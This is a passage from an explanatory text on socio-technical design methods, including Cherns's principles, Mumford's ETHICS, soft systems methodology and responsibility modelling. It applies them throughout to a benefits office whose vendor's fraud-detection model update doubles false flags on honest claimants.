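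The principle also requires designers to fix whatever is essential. The order in which caseworkers read flags is surely not essential. The 30-minute rule is harder to judge. As a fixed quota, it stops caseworkers from spending ten minutes on an obvious mistake and an hour on a difficult claim, but without any minimum, reviews could shrink to 18 minutes. Perhaps the office should specify what a caseworker has to check before refusing a claim and leave the time open.

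Incompletion is the principle that design never finishes, because new demands and conditions keep arising. Whoever installed the vendor's update redesigned five people's jobs, probably without realising it. Kleiner sets a timetable for redesign, with weekly reviews by the team making the changes and a review by outsiders every six months. The benefits office could not wait for the outside review while 44 flags a day went unread. But a group whose work changes every month will struggle to tell which change helped.

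The remaining principles concern where control and information belong. Cherns held that people should eliminate variances if they can, and otherwise control them as close as possible to where they arise. In *Socio-technical Design*, Mumford adds that the group that experiences a problem should solve it rather than leave it to supervisors. When a conveyor breaks at a coal face, both principles lead to the same result. In the benefits office they lead to different results, because the variance arises at the vendor but the caseworkers experience it. Testing updates would control the variance near its source, while capping the flags would give control to the caseworkers.

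Davis, Challenger and colleagues (2014), in *Advancing socio-technical systems thinking*, report that researchers have linked the chance to resolve problems at source to higher productivity, motivation and well-being. This finding applies to employees who can reach the source. Under the principle of power and authority, people responsible for a job should command the resources it requires. The caseworkers, however, answer for their decisions but have no say over how many flags they receive.

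In Cherns's scheme, information should go first to the people who need it in order to act. Bureaucracies tend to collect figures on a group's efficiency and send them to management. In the benefits office, caseworkers should get the weekly count of false flags and the results of appeals before their managers do. Advance notice of the update would have been even more useful.

Cherns's principle of boundary location is that boundaries between groups should fall at natural breaks in the work, such as a change of time or technology, and should not stop people on either side from sharing what they know. The boundary between the vendor and the office exists because of a purchase, and it separates the people who can change the model from the people who know which flags were wrong. The office could remove the boundary by building its own model, but few benefits offices could manage that. Sending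 the outcomes of reviews back to the vendor would be cheaper.

### Clegg's additions

Chris Clegg, one of the researchers behind the confectionery trial, published another set of principles in 2000. McKay and colleagues list seven "meta-principles" that govern the approach as a whole. Under these principles, design is systemic, involves choices, and has values and mindsets at its center. It is an extended social process and is itself socially shaped. It is also contingent, meaning that no single solution is best everywhere, and it should reflect the needs of the business, its users and their managers.

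Cherns had mostly described a good work system and how to reach it. Clegg paid more attention to the designers, whose assumptions become part of the system. In the benefits office, that would mean asking who chose the model and how they defined success. If they thought only about catching fraud, nobody may have asked the vendor about false positives.

Davis and colleagues, who include Clegg, also acknowledge the common criticism that much socio-technical work has softened the impact of information technology, by rearranging the people around it or winning their support, without influencing the technology's design. Hiring four more caseworkers to cope with a bad update would be an example.

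### Two revisions for AI

Xu and Gao compared AI with older computing and concluded that the principles needed updating. In their view, an AI system can learn, may be a collaborator as well as a tool, and may produce biased or unpredictable output. They propose nine principles, starting with a "human-centered" version of joint optimisation. Under four of these, people lead the collaboration, keep ultimate authority over decisions, retain key roles, and guide what humans and machines learn from each other. The rest cover adaptability, ethics, transparency and design at several levels, from the individual user up to society. Xu and Gao say their principles still need validation.

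The principle of human authority would not have helped anyone detect the vendor's update, because caseworkers could still decide every flagged claim afterward, though in 18 minutes instead of 30. The list also has no equivalent of Cherns's principle of controlling variances at their source, which would have led someone to look at the vendor.

Herrmann focuses more on daily work. He and his colleagues had drawn the original rules of thumb from 17 papers and checked them against 306 recorded problems. The largest share of those problems concerned visibility, meaning whether people can see how the work is going. In the version for AI, visibility also covers the model's training data and its effects on people outside the system. People can provide some of the explanation, so a caseworker who cannot make sense of a flag should be able to ask a data analyst or a developer.

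Herrmann also prefers temporary, reversible interventions to a stop button, because stopping an automated process completely can be risky if some of the people involved don't know it has stopped. In the benefits office, that might mean returning to the previous version of the model for a week instead of switching it off and leaving 1,000 claims a day unscreened. His revision would probably have exposed the bad update sooner than Xu and Gao's. But he took the new material on AI from published guidelines, not from observed failures, so the check against 306 problems is weak evidence for that material.

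His most important criticism is that the older principles give too little weight to fairness to people outside the system, because they focus on those inside it. If the benefits office hired four more caseworkers, every review would take 30 minutes again, the queue would disappear, and decisions would go out on time. But the number of honest claimants who come under suspicion each day would rise from 49 to 98.

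Herrmann suggests an additional principle, "value implantation", under which the people in the system would make fairness part of their own values and responsibilities. On its own, this would leave claimants dependent on other people's consciences. The office could also build fairness into the variance analysis by treating any day with more than, say, 60 false flags as a variance, even if the staff could easily handle the reviews.

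### Can general principles choose between two designs?

Suppose the office can either test updates or cap the flags at 70, but not both. The principle of control at source favours the test, but Mumford's point about the group that experiences the problem favours the cap. So does minimal critical specification, if the caseworkers set the cap themselves. The principles are not weighted, so counting how many favour each option does not settle the choice.

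If the office refuses the update after a test, it goes back to 16 true flags and 49 false ones a day. Under the cap, it would have between 10 and 16 true flags and between 54 and 60 false ones. The test is therefore better against this update, but it would do nothing about a surge in claims, such as the one after the factory closure. The cap would protect review time in both cases. The choice depends on whether an update like this one or a surge is more likely, which the office can't learn from a list of principles.

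Defenders of the principles can reply that a list should be expected to prompt debate, not to decide. Xu and Gao quote an earlier description of such principles as "guides to critical evaluation of design alternatives". Herrmann calls his own "heuristics" because he thinks principles can have only tentative validity in such a fast-moving field. On this view, a list is useful if it leads a team to ask a question it would otherwise have skipped, such as who would be the first to find out about a bad update.

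This defence is reasonable, but researchers could test it by giving the list to one of two design teams and comparing what the teams find. Herrmann's 306 problems do not provide such a test, because he and his colleagues used them to check whether the heuristics covered problems people had already found, not whether the heuristics helped anyone find them.

More specific theories are possible, at least in narrower fields. *What To Do When You Can't Have It All* presents a theory of how an organisation's social and technical features depend on one another. The theory distinguished higher-performing manufacturers from lower-performing ones, and more than 50 American industrial sites have used software based on it. A benefits office could not simply adopt a theory tested on manufacturers, but it could compare its own options by simulation. McKay and colleagues recommend simulating people and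 machines that follow set rules, so that designers can see how different divisions of work might perform. To build such a model, the office would need to know how often caseworkers make mistakes when they have 18 minutes and when they have 30.

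## Designing with the people affected

Variance analysis includes asking workers how they see their jobs, but someone else can still do the designing. Enid Mumford, who took socio-technical design into offices, thought the future users of a system should help design it. Her view fits Cherns's principle that a design process should match its aims, though she seems to have come to that view partly by accident.

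In the 1970s Turners Asbestos Cement, a British maker of building products, planned to move its sales office onto computer terminals. *A Lifetime of Theory and Action on the Ethical Use of Computers* (Porra and Hirschheim, 2007) describes how Mumford surveyed the clerks' job satisfaction and discussed the results with them in small groups, where it was suggested that they might think about solutions. Mumford forgot about the suggestion and passed the survey to the technical designers, who worked out a new system and presented it to the clerks. The clerks did not applaud. A senior clerk politely explained that they had been designing a work structure too and presented it, and the company adopted the clerks' version.

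### The ETHICS method

Mumford went on to develop ETHICS, short for Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems. A group of users, managers and computer specialists works through it together. Leitch and Warren (2010), in *ETHICS*, describe an early version with seven steps and a later one with fifteen. Both run roughly as follows:

1. Diagnose needs. The group asks whether anything has to change, sets the boundaries of the system and describes the present work. It looks for weak links, which are much the same as variances, and uses a questionnaire to find out what people want from their jobs.
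2. Set objectives for efficiency and for job satisfaction, and rank them.
3. Develop organisational options and technical options side by side.
4. Pair the options, drop pairs that do not fit, and score the rest against both sets of objectives.
5. Design the best pair in detail, down to data flows and responsibilities.
6. Put it into practice.
7. Evaluate the result against the objectives.

Mumford defined job satisfaction as a good fit between what people seek from work and what their jobs require of them. A job can therefore be a poor fit because it demands too much, as well as because it is dull.

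The method allows three levels of participation. At the consultative level, an existing committee runs the change and asks staff how it would affect them. At the representative level, a cross-section of staff joins the design group with the same powers as its other members. At the consensus level, all the staff affected take part and elect the design group.

Suppose the caseworkers in the benefits office form such a group with a manager and someone from the computer unit. They consider whether to split reviews between three checkers and two callers or have one caseworker do each review from start to finish. They also consider whether the software should assign the day's 65 flags to named caseworkers each morning or hold them in a shared queue. The table shows how many flags would be left over when one caseworker is off sick (a caller, if the work is split), and the group's invented score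 for job satisfaction.

| | Split work | Whole reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Flags allotted by name | 32 or 33 left over; satisfaction 3/10 | 13 left over; satisfaction 8/10 |
| Shared queue | 30 left over; satisfaction 2/10 | 9 left over; satisfaction 6/10 |

Whole reviews are better on both measures, whichever software the office picks. The choice of software is harder because a shared queue works better when staff are absent, but caseworkers prefer to have their own claims so that they can follow each one through to any appeal. The group might therefore ask for software that assigns flags to named caseworkers but releases an absent colleague's flags to the others. That would leave nine over and keep the higher score. A computer unit that chose the software by itself, based on speed, would probably have bought the shared queue without learning that caseworkers want to follow their claims through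 to appeal.

Rolls-Royce used this kind of pairing in its supplier invoice department, where the staff were ageing and demoralised. The systems analyst worked on the technical side while a group of clerks drew up three ways to organise the work. They settled on teams that each handled all dealings with certain suppliers, and whose members would learn one another's jobs within two years. Some clerks found this too demanding and asked to stay on routine work, so the company set up a service centre for them. Porra and Hirschheim report that the department became motivated and knowledgeable, but give no figures for its work before or after.

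### XSEL at Digital

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, assembled machines to order from many parts. Its salespeople had to list every part to quote a price and tell the factory what to build. Few of them were engineers, and their mistakes cost the company millions of dollars a year. Digital's factories already had a successful expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise, to show how parts fitted together. But it could not fix an order that was wrong from the start, so in the early 1980s Digital began building another expert system, XSEL, for the sales offices.

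According to Mumford (1996), in *Designing for Freedom in a Technical World*, participation by Digital's sales force had become "a necessity rather than an ideal". The company believed that salespeople would refuse to use a system they had not helped to design, and the sales force was powerful enough to do so.

The design group consisted of salespeople and technical experts, with Mumford assisting. Two questionnaires covered job satisfaction and efficiency. The salespeople then specified what they needed, the engineers built a prototype, the salespeople tried it out, and the cycle began again. This took about three years. Most of the sales force could not attend meetings, so the group e-mailed a report of each one to every American sales office and asked for views when it could not settle a question itself. Testers could also use the program itself to record their approval or dismay.

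By the time XSEL was ready, the sales offices were enthusiastic. It threatened nobody's job and promised to save people from embarrassing errors. Mumford says that it worked fairly successfully across the United States for a number of years, and *Socio-technical Design* counts it among her successes. Porra and Hirschheim report that the sales force later gradually stopped using XSEL, and the errors increased again. It added an administrative step to the job, and it was slow. The mature system had to work through 15,000 rules, and salespeople could produce a rough configuration faster in their heads.

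The design group kept meeting after the launch, so a lack of consultation does not explain the decline. Porra and Hirschheim point out that the project produced software but did not reorganise a department, and that the salespeople did not see the changes to their work as an improvement. The project seems to have neglected the organisational half of ETHICS. The participants had also tested XSEL while it was still growing, and may not have foreseen how slow it would become.

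None of these accounts gives error rates, so it is hard to say how much XSEL helped while people used it. Mumford is the main source, and by her own account Digital's head paid her salary for a while. Still, the case is good evidence that people can help design an AI component, welcome it, and later abandon it. Digital drew a favourable lesson and wrote guidelines for managing later projects, based on socio-technical principles.

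### When people disagree about the purpose

Digital's engineers and salespeople at least agreed that wrong orders were bad. ETHICS relies on that sort of agreement, and Mumford had design groups start by agreeing on the problem. Peter Checkland, a systems researcher at Lancaster University, developed soft systems methodology for situations where people disagree about what the system is for. He set it out in *Systems Thinking, Systems Practice* (1981).

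The analysts begin with a rich picture, a drawing of the situation that includes people's worries and quarrels as well as the formal structure. For the benefits office, it might show a minister anxious about headlines, managers watching the queue, caseworkers short of time, a vendor outside the building, and a claimant waiting for rent money.

Next they write root definitions. Each is a short statement of what a system does, for whom and why, as seen from one point of view. The managers might write:

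*A system in which caseworkers review the claims a model flags and refuse the fraudulent ones, to protect public money.*

An association of claimants might write:

*A system in which caseworkers settle doubts about claims quickly and fairly, so that everyone entitled to a benefit receives it.*

Checkland's checklist for a root definition has six elements, known by the initials CATWOE.

| Element | Managers' definition | Claimants' definition |
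|---|---|---|
| Customers: who gains or suffers | Taxpayers, people who commit fraud | Claimants under suspicion |
| Actors: who does the work | Caseworkers, vendor | Caseworkers, claimants, people who hear appeals |
| Transformation: what changes into what | Unchecked claims into claims without the frauds | Doubtful claims into correct decisions |
| Worldview: what makes this worth doing | Missed fraud is the main failure | Refusing an honest claim is at least as bad as paying a false one |
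| Owner: who could stop it | Ministry | Ministry |
| Environment: what the system must take as given | 35 hours of review a day | 35 hours of review a day, the right to appeal |

The analysts derive a conceptual model from each definition. It consists of the smallest set of connected activities that would carry out the transformation, plus some way to monitor them, and isn't meant to describe the real office. The managers' model would include checking a sample of unflagged claims, because nobody is looking for the frauds missed by the software that flags claims. The claimants' model would include telling people why they are under suspicion, hearing their side, and deciding within a time limit.

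The two definitions also lead to opposite views of the vendor's more sensitive setting, which catches two more frauds a day and flags 49 more honest claims. Under the managers' definition, catching the extra frauds is a gain, and the office needs nine caseworkers to review all the flags. The extra false flags are a failure under the claimants' definition, even if the office hires the staff, and the contract should limit such flags.

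Finally, everyone compares the models with practice, asking whether each activity happens now, who does it, and how anyone would know whether it was done well. Both models require someone to count the flags that prove wrong, and nobody in the office does. Managers and claimants could agree to start counting without agreeing on anything else. Checkland looked for changes like this, which make sense in light of the models and which the people involved can accept. However, if the ministry rejects the claimants' definition, the method gives the claimants no way to insist on it.

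### Objections and replies

Leitch and Warren list slowness and cost among the standard complaints about ETHICS. Mumford responded with a shorter version, QUICKethics. At SKIL, a Dutch maker of power tools, she interviewed nine managers separately, using one questionnaire instead of two, and allowed two days for group discussion. The managers agreed on the core of a new planning system. But the group included only managers, so at least some of the time saved came from leaving other people out.

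Another complaint is that unskilled users cannot design. The clerks at Turners are a counterexample, though they designed their own office, not a computer program. A subtler complaint is that users can't picture what new technology could do, so they ask for a tidier form of what they have. Prototypes help with this, as they did at Digital.

Critics also say that ETHICS takes away managers' right to manage. The opposite worry, that managers keep the final say and participation changes little, seems at least as serious. In McGraw Hill's *CompuSys*, a textbook case about a large computer company, the project leaders invited sales representatives to test an early version of a program for configuring orders. The representatives complained that it was slow, awkward and unconnected to the software they used for quotations. The leaders promised to fix this but took until 1985 to link the two programs,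 and quotations still took longer with the new program than without it. The representatives had no power to stop the project, which ran until 1992, ten years after their complaints. By then one leader had died and the other had left, and a new vice president ended it.

Mumford's answer was that a design group gains power by agreeing among itself. This may be true of a sales force that managers fear, but the law can give workers more power. *Socio-technical Design* recounts that in West Germany in the 1970s, employers needed the agreement of works councils, which represented employees, before they reorganised work. This gave workers a veto through their representatives, but socio-technical consultants elsewhere criticised the arrangement because it left shop-floor workers out of the discussions.

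Participants may also help to eliminate their own jobs. If the caseworkers' advice helped the vendor to halve the false flags, the model would raise about 40 flags a day. Reviewing them would take about 20 hours, so three caseworkers could do it instead of five. French and American unions had similar suspicions about job redesign in the 1970s. An obvious remedy is to guarantee jobs before the design work begins. Without a guarantee, caseworkers might reasonably decide not to mention that flags on seasonal workers are nearly always wrong. XSEL threatened nobody's job, which was one reason the sales offices welcomed it.

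Like the older design principles, ETHICS has little to offer people outside the organisation. Mumford wanted direct users to play a major part in design and indirect users to be consulted on whatever affects them, but claimants are not users. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) argue that calls for participation in AI have a similar gap because they often focus on end users. From interviews with other people whom AI affects or relies on, they conclude that meaningful participation requires information, then consent, and then the power to act. Past claimants, whose records trained the fraud model, may not even have had the information.

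The office could give claimants seats in the design group. It would have to decide which claimants, since someone wrongly flagged last month may want different things from someone who has never had trouble. A claimant who depends on the office for next month's rent may also not feel free to criticise it.

### Participation in AI projects

Organisations that publish guidance on responsible AI now widely recommend participation. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, analysed 56 guidance documents, which list a shift in decision power towards affected people among the expected benefits of participation. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten, and found that companies involved outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as value to the customer and compliance with rules. Digital had a similar motive, since it wanted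 its salespeople to use the product.

The practical benefits have some support. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies in fields such as logistics and clinical decision support which suggest that frontline users can improve a system's performance and notice risks that developers miss. To get these benefits, developers only have to listen to users, not give them any power.

It seems fairly rare for participants to have real power over a design. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles about software developed with outside participants, in most of which the participants had no influence over the core objectives. They also cite a review of academic AI projects that found a similar pattern. Both reviews cover academic work, where commercial pressure is presumably weaker, so companies may well do worse. There seems to be no good figure for how often participants can stop a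 project.

In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects and found that people most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it, and less often in developing or training the model. Their involvement in defining the problem is encouraging, because the largest choices are made at that stage. But the map includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, so it cannot show how common such influence is. It also relies mainly on sources in English and German.

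The timing of consultation matters as well as formal rights. *The Right to AI* (2025), which looks at nine participatory projects, notes that late consultation often feels tokenistic because the fundamental choices have already been made. Early consultation is also inadequate if it stops at launch. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which expert institutions define the problem, choose the measures of success and control updates, while the public may only comment. In the benefits office, caseworkers and claimants could spend months helping to choose a model and its threshold, and the vendor could then release an update, without consulting them, that doubles the number of false flags.

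## Building socio-technical analysis into systems engineering

ETHICS and soft systems methodology both require an organisation to run its projects in a special way, and few engineers adopted them. In 2011 Gordon Baxter and Ian Sommerville, computer scientists at the University of St Andrews, tried to explain why. They proposed instead to bring socio-technical analysis into systems engineering, the discipline of specifying, building and running large systems made of many parts.

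### Why engineers left the methods alone

Baxter's chapter in the University of St Andrews' *Socio Technical Systems Engineering Handbook* lists eight problems with socio-technical design methods. Writers used terms inconsistently, even for what counts as a socio-technical system. They had no settled way to decide where a system's boundary lies, and tended to describe its technical parts in more detail than its social parts. Humanistic and managerial values clashed, and there were no agreed criteria for success, partly, Baxter says, because social results are difficult to evaluate. The methods gave little help in finding the right users and stakeholders, and some disciplines did not understand what others could contribute. The methods also looked dated because they had changed little while organisations changed a great deal.

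The remaining problem probably bothers engineers most, though Baxter gives no figures on which of the eight put off the most engineers. Baxter says that the methods concentrate on analysis at the expense of synthesis, because they describe systems that have already been built but do not help anyone to build a good one. Variance analysis, for example, can trace wrong refusals in the benefits office back to the vendor's update. An engineer then needs a clause for the contract and a requirement for the software, but the method leaves both to be worked out under "make design proposals". The criticism is less fair to ETHICS, which includes detailed design.

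Engineers already had user-centred design, which is supposed to keep users' needs in view. John Rooksby, in the same handbook, thinks its methods are too idealised. In the projects he and his colleagues studied, the users who took part were often those the organisation could most easily spare. Teams often stopped involving users as deadlines approached. Engineers have to satisfy the customer who pays for the system, who is rarely the person who uses it and may care more about cost and delivery dates than about usability.

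### Two kinds of activity

Baxter and Sommerville propose socio-technical systems engineering, which keeps the usual engineering process and adds two kinds of activity. Sensitisation and awareness means showing the people involved in a project what the others care about and how the work is really done. Constructive engagement means using that knowledge in decisions made by the developers who build the system and the managers who reorganise work around it. These two groups often have different backgrounds and work separately.

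Sensitisation can be quick. *Fitting software to the organisation* (Sommerville, 2008) suggests that ten minutes on a hospital ward will teach a developer why software must let people restart easily after an interruption. It also describes a hospital where patients check in at a central point but ward nurses check them out. On the maternity ward, at least two patients normally leave for every one who arrived, because babies are born there, and the nurses have time for the paperwork. On the cardiac ward, emergencies are common, and nurses deal with them before checking anyone out. A standard procedure would suit one ward at the expense of the other. Sommerville therefore wants analysts to find out why a difference exists before they remove it, since it may be habit or may have a good local reason.

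The table shows how the two kinds of activity might fit into the purchase of the fraud model in the benefits office.

| Stage | Sensitisation and awareness | Constructive engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Buyers spend a morning watching reviews | The contract requires notice of updates and lets the office refuse them |
| Requirements | The vendor's engineers watch caseworkers deal with interruptions | A fieldworker checks each requirement against the 35 hours available |
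| Design and testing | Developers learn what a false flag costs a claimant | Caseworkers test the software on a full day's queue |
| Deployment | Managers learn how their targets affect reviews | Managers and the computer unit agree staffing and a launch date together |
| Operation | The vendor learns which flags were wrong | The office changes its procedures and software in the light of experience |

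An engineer can write down and check most of the items in the last column, which partly answers the complaint about analysis without synthesis. But awareness of socio-technical issues does not fund work on them, and buyers who have watched the reviews may still choose the cheaper contract.

The later rows matter because Sommerville measures "time to value", which runs from the decision that an organisation needs a system, past its launch, until people use it effectively. This includes a period of "domestication", in which the work and the software adapt to each other. He recommends leaving room for this in the design, with features such as a free-text box on every form and an emergency mode in which the software logs what people did and why instead of enforcing rules. In one museum's cataloguing system, people used the free-text box in half of the entries.

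### Watching air traffic controllers

The approach grew out of work at Lancaster University in the early 1990s, where Sommerville's software engineers worked with sociologists. The sociologists practised ethnography, a method from anthropology in which a researcher observes people closely in their own surroundings, often for a long time. *Ethnographically-informed systems development for air traffic control* (Bentley, Rodden and colleagues, 1992) describes how the researchers used such a study at the London Air Traffic Control Centre to work out what an electronic display for controllers should do.

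The staff worked in 16 suites, each with two controllers, two assistants and a sector chief, who could see and overhear one another. They had radar and could talk to pilots by radio, but they also relied on paper. The University of St Andrews' *Multiple Representations of Information* describes how they displayed rows of flight progress strips where the whole suite could see them. A computer printed a strip for each flight, with details such as its flight number, height, route and destination.

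When controllers changed a flight's height or route, they wrote the change on its strip. The University of St Andrews' *Artifact as an Audit Trail* calls the resulting running record of what had happened to the flight an audit trail. A colleague could see the state of the sector at a glance without interrupting anyone. Controllers also put the strips in order by hand and pushed one out of line to mark a flight that might cause trouble.

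The observers concluded that controllers should keep sorting the strips by hand, even though the task looks clerical and a designer would naturally automate it. Placing a strip made the controller look at the flight and think about how it fitted in with the others. If the computer had sorted the strips, a new flight could have appeared in the right place without anybody noticing it. Designers usually prefer to let each user customise the display, but this was also doubtful here because colleagues would no longer be looking at the same thing. Bentley, Hughes and colleagues (1992) reported that ethnography can yield insights that contradict conventional thinking in systems design.

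A specification would probably have missed all this, because engineers usually start from the formal procedure, which covers what the strip contains and who may change it but not the attention that a controller pays while handling it. Interviews might not have revealed this either, since an experienced controller may no longer notice the sorting. Sommerville says fieldwork helps with requirements because organisations often do not understand their own processes and people find it hard to explain what they need.

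The engineers still had to turn the observations into a design. *Cooperative Systems Design*, by Sommerville, Bentley and colleagues, describes an experiment in which sociologists took part in the requirements analysis and the team built a prototype screen through which controllers could use a flight information system. The engineers learned to ask the fieldworkers four questions. The answers below are illustrative.

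1. Which features of the present system are unimportant? The paper itself, perhaps.
2. Which activities matter now only because there is little automation? Carrying strips from the printer to the suite.
3. Which features must the new system reproduce unchanged? Everyone at the suite can see every strip, and a person decides where each one goes.
4. Which activities could the new system support in a different way? Writing in a new height, which could happen on a screen if the old height stayed visible.

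These questions turn a story about work into something a developer can build and test. However, the prototype was a research tool, and nobody seems to have measured whether controllers worked more safely with it than with a design based on a conventional specification.

Ethnographers are also in an awkward position between users and designers. Hughes, Randall and Shapiro (1992), in *From ethnographic record to system design*, discuss the limits to how far they can act as a bridge, and the conflicts of interest that come with technical change. Suppose a fieldworker in the benefits office discovers that caseworkers skim the flags on seasonal workers. The vendor needs to know, since those flags are nearly always wrong. Sommerville advises keeping managers out of the observation but also says that no group should get a closed report, so the managers would eventually read about the skimming. Caseworkers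 who foresaw this might behave differently while being observed.

### Checking requirements against the work

Full ethnography is slow, and few organisations employ an ethnographer. The Lancaster group therefore developed a "quick and dirty" form, based on a short visit focused on particular problems. To help people without training, they suggested organising notes under three headings: the setting, the flow of work, and the social and organisational side. In a later method called Coherence, software engineers do the fieldwork themselves and record it, where possible, in diagrams other engineers already use.

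Sommerville came to think that fieldwork should usually start after the team has an outline of the requirements, so that the observer knows what to check. He calls this sanity checking. The observer asks how a new process would interact with everything else going on, what time or resources it would take from other work, and whether the people who have to carry it out would benefit.

By the group's own account, its two banking examples are clear successes. One financial institution wanted a new counter system that required tellers to enter all of a customer's details without interruption. This was impractical in a busy high-street branch, and after the fieldwork the institution changed the requirement so that tellers could add information bit by bit. Another wanted tellers to type possible sales leads straight into a database instead of noting them on paper for the back office. The observers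 warned that the typing would take time from serving customers and lengthen the queues. The institution dropped the system before building it, so this prediction was never tested.

A check of this kind might also save the benefits office from a reasonable-sounding mistake. Suppose the vendor offers to improve the model if caseworkers fill in a three-minute form on the outcome of every flag. The 65 forms would add 3.25 hours a day, bringing the total to 35.75 hours when the staff have 35. With one caseworker off sick, the other four could finish only 50 flags, so 15 would wait until the next day instead of nine. The caseworkers would probably fill in the forms carelessly, because they would be doing extra work for the vendor's benefit. An observer who had sat through a few reviews would know that caseworkers already enter each decision in the case file, and the software could send those decisions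 to the vendor instead.

The handbook's contributors admit that fieldwork has weaknesses. It shows how people work now but gives few clues about how they might work differently. It is easiest when everyone works in one room, and harder when people work across several sites and share electronic documents that an observer cannot easily follow. It also focuses on users, so it is less useful for requirements that belong to the whole organisation, such as security or legal compliance. In the benefits office, for example, an observer could watch the caseworkers for a month without seeing the vendor change the model.

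### Who should notice that the model has changed?

Responsibility modelling was designed for duties that cross organisational boundaries. It began in 1993 as part of a method called ORDIT. *Responsibility Modelling*, by Lock, Sommerville and Storer, defines a responsibility as a duty to achieve, maintain or avoid some state, within the norms of the organisation and of society. The duty includes doing the work and answering for it.

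An analyst builds a model roughly as follows:

1. List the responsibilities and draw each one as a box with rounded corners.
2. Attach the agent who holds each responsibility, which may be a person, a role or an organisation.
3. Attach the resources that the agent needs, such as a report, a database or a vehicle.
4. Ask where the agent's information comes from and how it arrives, what the agent records, and what happens if the information is missing, wrong, incomplete, late or early.
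5. Go through the hazards with a short list of keywords: early, late, never, insufficient and incorrect. For each one that applies, write down the risk, the consequences and what to do about it.

The keywords come from HAZOPS, which the chemical company ICI developed in the 1970s to identify what could go wrong in a plant. Lock and colleagues use fewer keywords than HAZOPS does. They rate risks in words such as "low" or "severe" because they doubt that untrained people could estimate probabilities consistently.

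The researchers tried the method on the flood plan for Carlisle, a city in northern England. Such emergency plans are long documents that several organisations share. When the researchers drew the model, the box for collecting information about evacuees had no agent attached to it, so nobody had that job. In flood plans for the surrounding county, they also found that lists of people to evacuate left out temporary residents of caravan parks, so the plans in effect treated the parks as empty.

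For the benefits office, the model might begin like this:

| Responsibility | Agent | Resources needed | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the office about an update | Nobody; the contract does not mention it | A description of the changes, a named contact | Unassigned |
| Notice that the model's flags have changed | Nobody | A daily count of claims and flags | Unassigned, and nobody receives the count |
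| Test an update before use | Vendor and computer unit | Old claims, both versions of the model | Duplicated, so each may leave it to the other |
| Accept or refuse an update | Managers | Test results, a contract that allows refusal | Assigned, but without the resources |
| Decide flagged claims | Caseworkers | 30 minutes for each flag | Assigned, but short of hours after the update |

The vendor's bad update got through because of the first four rows, and the caseworkers in the fifth had to cope with it. The office could fix the second row cheaply. The model normally flags 65 of 1,000 claims, and chance alone would rarely move the daily count by more than about 15. After the update it flags 114. Let F be the number of fraudulent claims that would produce this total if the model had not changed:

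0.80F + 0.05(1,000 − F) = 114, so F ≈ 85

Fraud would have had to more than quadruple overnight, from 20 cases a day to 85, so anyone who received the daily count would have good reason to call the vendor on the first afternoon. Waiting five working days puts another 245 honest claims under suspicion.

The count would not reveal an update that flagged the same number of claims but different people. To catch that, the office could run the same 100 old claims through the model every morning and check whether any results change. If the 100 were typical, an update as large as this one would leave all of them unchanged less than 1% of the time. The office would need the vendor's permission to run this test and someone with time to read the results, so both go into the system model as resources too.

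The notation has symbols for human and organisational agents, so the analyst would enter the fraud model as a resource and would have to name a person or an organisation to hold each responsibility connected with it. This is useful when people are inclined to say that "the system" checks something.

An analyst can still easily put the wrong name in an empty box. Caseworkers deal most directly with the false flags, but they have no spare time and no power over the vendor. The computer unit can install or block software but may not know what a bad flag looks like. Responsibility modelling identifies the choice but doesn't show how to make it. Lock and colleagues say the method has been most useful for analysis and needs more work before it can help an organisation plan new responsibilities. Baxter had made much the same complaint about the older methods.

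*Formalised Responsibility Modelling for Automated Socio-Technical Systems Analysis* (Simpson, 2017) gives responsibility models a formal structure so that software can analyse them. That would help with a plan involving dozens of agencies, where a person might overlook a responsibility assigned to nobody. However, the software can only check responsibilities that somebody has entered, and it can't tell whether the manager assigned to one knows about it. STPA, a method from safety engineering, examines the same kind of gap through the commands and feedback that pass between people and machines.

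### What the standards now include

The main international standard for systems engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, covers a system's life from the first analysis of a need to disposal. It allows people, processes and procedures to count as elements of a system alongside hardware and software, so caseworkers can be part of the fraud-detection system as well as its users. It also requires engineers to establish what stakeholders need before writing technical requirements, but it lets them choose the method. An office could probably satisfy that part of the standard with two meetings and a questionnaire, without watching anyone review a flag.

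Human systems integration deals with people more thoroughly. It is a branch of systems engineering that grew largely out of military procurement, including a US Army programme of the 1980s. While the design can still change, planners consider how many people a system will need, what skills and training they must have, and whether they can operate it safely. In the benefits office, planners would have worked out before the purchase that a 5% false-flag rate required five caseworkers and a 10% rate required nine. But the method focuses mainly on the people who operate and maintain a system, so planners could easily overlook claimants here too.

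Newer guidance adds steps for AI. ISO/IEC 5338, published in 2023, adapts the standard life-cycle processes to AI systems and includes continuous validation, or checking that a model still performs acceptably once it is in use. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, from the same year, recommends that organisations document who is responsible for managing AI risks and plan how they will monitor a system after deployment. An office that followed both would be much less likely to leave the second row of the table empty, though neither document can provide the hours or the contract.

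Systems engineers have taken up the vocabulary of socio-technical systems. Palmer's entry on the subject in their reference work cites Baxter and Sommerville and highlights stakeholder-led modelling. The theme of a 2026 research conference announced in INCOSE's systems engineering magazine, *INSIGHT* (2026), was digital twins for "21st Century Sociotechnical Systems". A digital twin is a computer model updated with data from the real system it represents. A twin of the benefits office could predict the queue under a new threshold, but it would leave out the skimming of flags on seasonal workers unless someone had discovered this and added it to the model.

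A conference theme is weak evidence about what engineers do on ordinary projects. In the same issue of the magazine, a diagram by Richard Beasley shows obstacles to embedding systems engineering in a company, including missing "soft skills", too many competing initiatives and too little time to reflect. If companies struggle to adopt systems engineering itself, they may be reluctant to add socio-technical analysis to it.

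### Use and evaluation of the 2011 framework

No published study seems to have tested Baxter and Sommerville's framework as a whole. Their paper listed remaining research problems, including how to apply socio-technical approaches cost-effectively, which still looks unresolved. Later writers have used the paper's diagnosis. H. P. N. Hughes and colleagues, for instance, cite the paper to support the point that the socio-technical approach is widely recognised but can be hard to put into practice.

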